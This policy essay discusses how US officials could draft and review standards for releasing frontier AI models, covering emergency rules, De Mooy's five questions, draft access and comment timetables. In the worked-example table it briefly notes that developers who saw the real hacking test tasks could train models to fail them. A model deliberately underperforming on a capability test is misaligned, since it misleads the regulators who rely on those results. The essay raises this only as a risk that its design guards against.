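Sometimes officials can't wait for comments. If a new model can break into hospital networks, they may need a rule within days. They can put the rule into effect first, open it to comment immediately, and let it lapse on a fixed date unless they replace it with a version that takes the comments into account.

American workplace safety law has such a procedure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard when workers face grave danger. The standard takes effect at once and serves as a proposal for a permanent one, which the agency is supposed to finish within six months. In June 2021 OSHA used this power to protect health workers from COVID-19. It could not complete a permanent standard in time and withdrew most of the emergency rule that December. The deadline kept the rule from becoming permanent by default,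 but it left health workers without most of the rule's protections while the pandemic continued.

Without a deadline, officials can ignore the comments. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 on a sample of major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. The agencies invited comments afterward on 77 of these rules, but for 26 of them they never issued a follow-up rule or otherwise responded.

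Comments that arrive after a rule takes effect are also less likely to change it, because companies have already built systems to comply with the first version and a leading developer that helped write it will defend it. Officials could evade the expiry date by repeatedly renewing the rule. One way to prevent this is to allow a single renewal, and only after officials publish their answers to the comments. A six-month limit with one three-month extension would give them nine months, which is probably enough for a short AI standard if they start reading comments in the first week.

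### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, published five questions about the August framework the day after the White House showed it to companies. She accepted that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but she was concerned about whether officials would follow a predictable process or do as they liked. The table lists her questions, the answers she wanted, and the stage each question mainly concerns.

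| Question | What she asked for | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of capability, a standard of evidence and a decision process | Access to the standard |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, with release by default | The review of models |
| Who decides who gets early access, and how? | Published criteria | The review of models |
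| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | Written reasons, a way out of restrictions, and an appeal to another authority | The review of models |
| What will the public be told, and when? | Yearly statistics, reports to Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | The results of reviews |

To answer De Mooy's five questions, the administration would have to publish at least some of the final framework, but it wouldn't have to show anyone a draft. It could answer all five by publishing rules that three companies had edited in private. De Mooy also worried about a permanent system taking shape without input from researchers, civil society or the public, so she would probably want open drafting too.

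Her boldest proposal is release by default. Officials who wanted to keep restricting a model after the deadline would have to name a legal power and explain why they were using it. A review could then no longer drag on just because nobody had made a decision. The danger is that testers might find a serious flaw on the last day. De Mooy would let officials end a review by imposing conditions, limiting who can use the model or setting a fixed delay, as long as they gave written reasons. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to add court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn a restriction.

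De Mooy's third question concerns the trusted partners, whose number she put at roughly 100. She found no published criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write and publish the criteria, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The criteria would depend on an organization's function, so a company that runs a power grid, for instance, might qualify.

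Publishing criteria would also avoid one of the government's objections. The government withheld its messages about trusted partners partly because, Bot Mutiny reported, officials had drawn the names from developers' confidential customer lists. General criteria would not reveal any customer. Like the proposal for independent assessors, this proposal mainly concerns the later review of models, but it could also open the drafting to others if NIST followed its usual practice and asked for comments on the criteria first.

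De Mooy would also require officials who stop reporting to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any exceptions. If the lapses continued, the program would expire unless it was reauthorized. The same penalties would suit the other designs, since a meeting log or an expiry date does little good if officials can ignore it.

### Who could read what: a worked example

Suppose officials have drafted a standard with four parts. The capability threshold requires any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take a hacking test, and lists the kinds of hacking that count. The test suite has 200 secret tasks and a secret passing score. The security requirements specify how to store a model during its review. The appeals procedure gives a developer ten days to appeal a decision to officials from another agency.

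The officials publish most of the draft on day 1 and take comments until day 45. They also write 20 sample tasks that resemble the real ones but don't count toward the score.

| Group | Threshold and appeals procedure | Test suite | Security requirements | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Day 1 | Sample tasks on day 1; never the real ones | Full text from day 1, in a secure room | They have to build the storage, but could train models to fail tasks they had seen |
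| Smaller builders | Day 1 | Same as leading developers | Same, if they register | Their next model may need a review |
| Legislators | Day 1 | Real tasks in a classified briefing before day 45 | Full text from day 1, in a secure room | They need to check that the secret parts don't contain policy choices |
| Allied governments | Day 1 | Real tasks before the first review, if they can protect them and add their own | Full text from day 1 for governments that will test models; a summary for others | Their companies and users are affected, and some can improve the tests |
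| The public | Day 1 | Sample tasks on day 1 | Summary on day 1 | Researchers can find errors, and customers can plan for delays |

In this plan, the leading developers lose their exclusive early look at the wording. Before day 1, officials can still ask them technical questions, such as how long it takes to set up secure storage, but the officials record the questions and answers in a public log. Cleared reviewers from outside the industry read all four parts, including the real tasks.

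State lawmakers should count as legislators here, at least for the public parts, since they would rarely have clearances for the real test tasks. Several states regulate frontier models, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists a declaration from California state senator Josh Becker among the filings in Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

The secure room is the weakest part of the plan. A company can send an engineer who memorizes what the draft says, and a leak becomes more likely as more companies register. Officials should therefore keep the locations and technical defenses of government facilities out of the draft. A developer needs to know what protection its own systems must provide, and it can learn the rest when it submits its model for review.

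### Equal access and unequal staff

Large companies would still benefit more from equal access to a draft because they have more people to review it. Suppose a careful response takes 120 hours. A leading developer that assigns six people full-time can finish in two and a half days. A startup whose only lawyer can spare eight hours a week needs 15 weeks, which is longer than even NIST's 90-day comment period.

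Extending the deadline helps less than sharing the work. If a funded reviewer published an analysis that saved the startup 90 of the 120 hours, it could finish the remaining 30 in less than four weeks. Officials could also summarize each clause in plain language and accept comments on one clause at a time, so that a small company could object to the definition of a covered model without having to respond to the whole draft.

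Officials can also give small companies lighter duties, so that they lose less by missing a consultation. The FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). However, size is an imperfect guide to danger, since a small developer can build a model with serious hacking ability.

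These measures would narrow the gap between large companies and startups but not close it, because a large company can also hire former officials, commission studies and follow up every comment with a phone call. A startup would still be much better off reading the draft in its spare time, with the help of someone else's analysis, than not seeing it at all.

### Delay and dilution

Opening a draft to more people can delay it, and can weaken it if each group wins a small exception. NIST's misuse guidelines became looser in several places after public comment, and the European code was more than two months late.

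A fixed timetable limits the delay, because officials don't need the commenters to agree. They can stop taking comments on day 45, answer them by day 75 and publish the final text on day 90. Since comments aren't counted as votes, 500 copies of the same letter need only one answer. If the danger is too urgent for a 90-day process, officials can issue a temporary emergency rule. They have less excuse for keeping a finished text secret for months, as happened with the August framework, because secrecy no longer saves time.

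Dilution is harder to prevent, but it also happens when drafting is private. The government's review period, for example, shrank from 90 days to 30 without public consultation. Adding independent testers, security experts and customers brings in some people who may want stricter duties and others who want exemptions of their own.

Written reasons make small concessions easier to notice. An official who has to explain ten exceptions in one document can see that together they exempt most of the models the standard was supposed to cover. Officials could also publish with each new draft an estimate of how many existing models it would cover. If the first draft covered 12 models and the second covered 5, commenters would know to ask why.

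None of this stops a leading developer from threatening to stay out of a voluntary standard, as Meta did with the European code. Congress could remove that threat by making the review compulsory.
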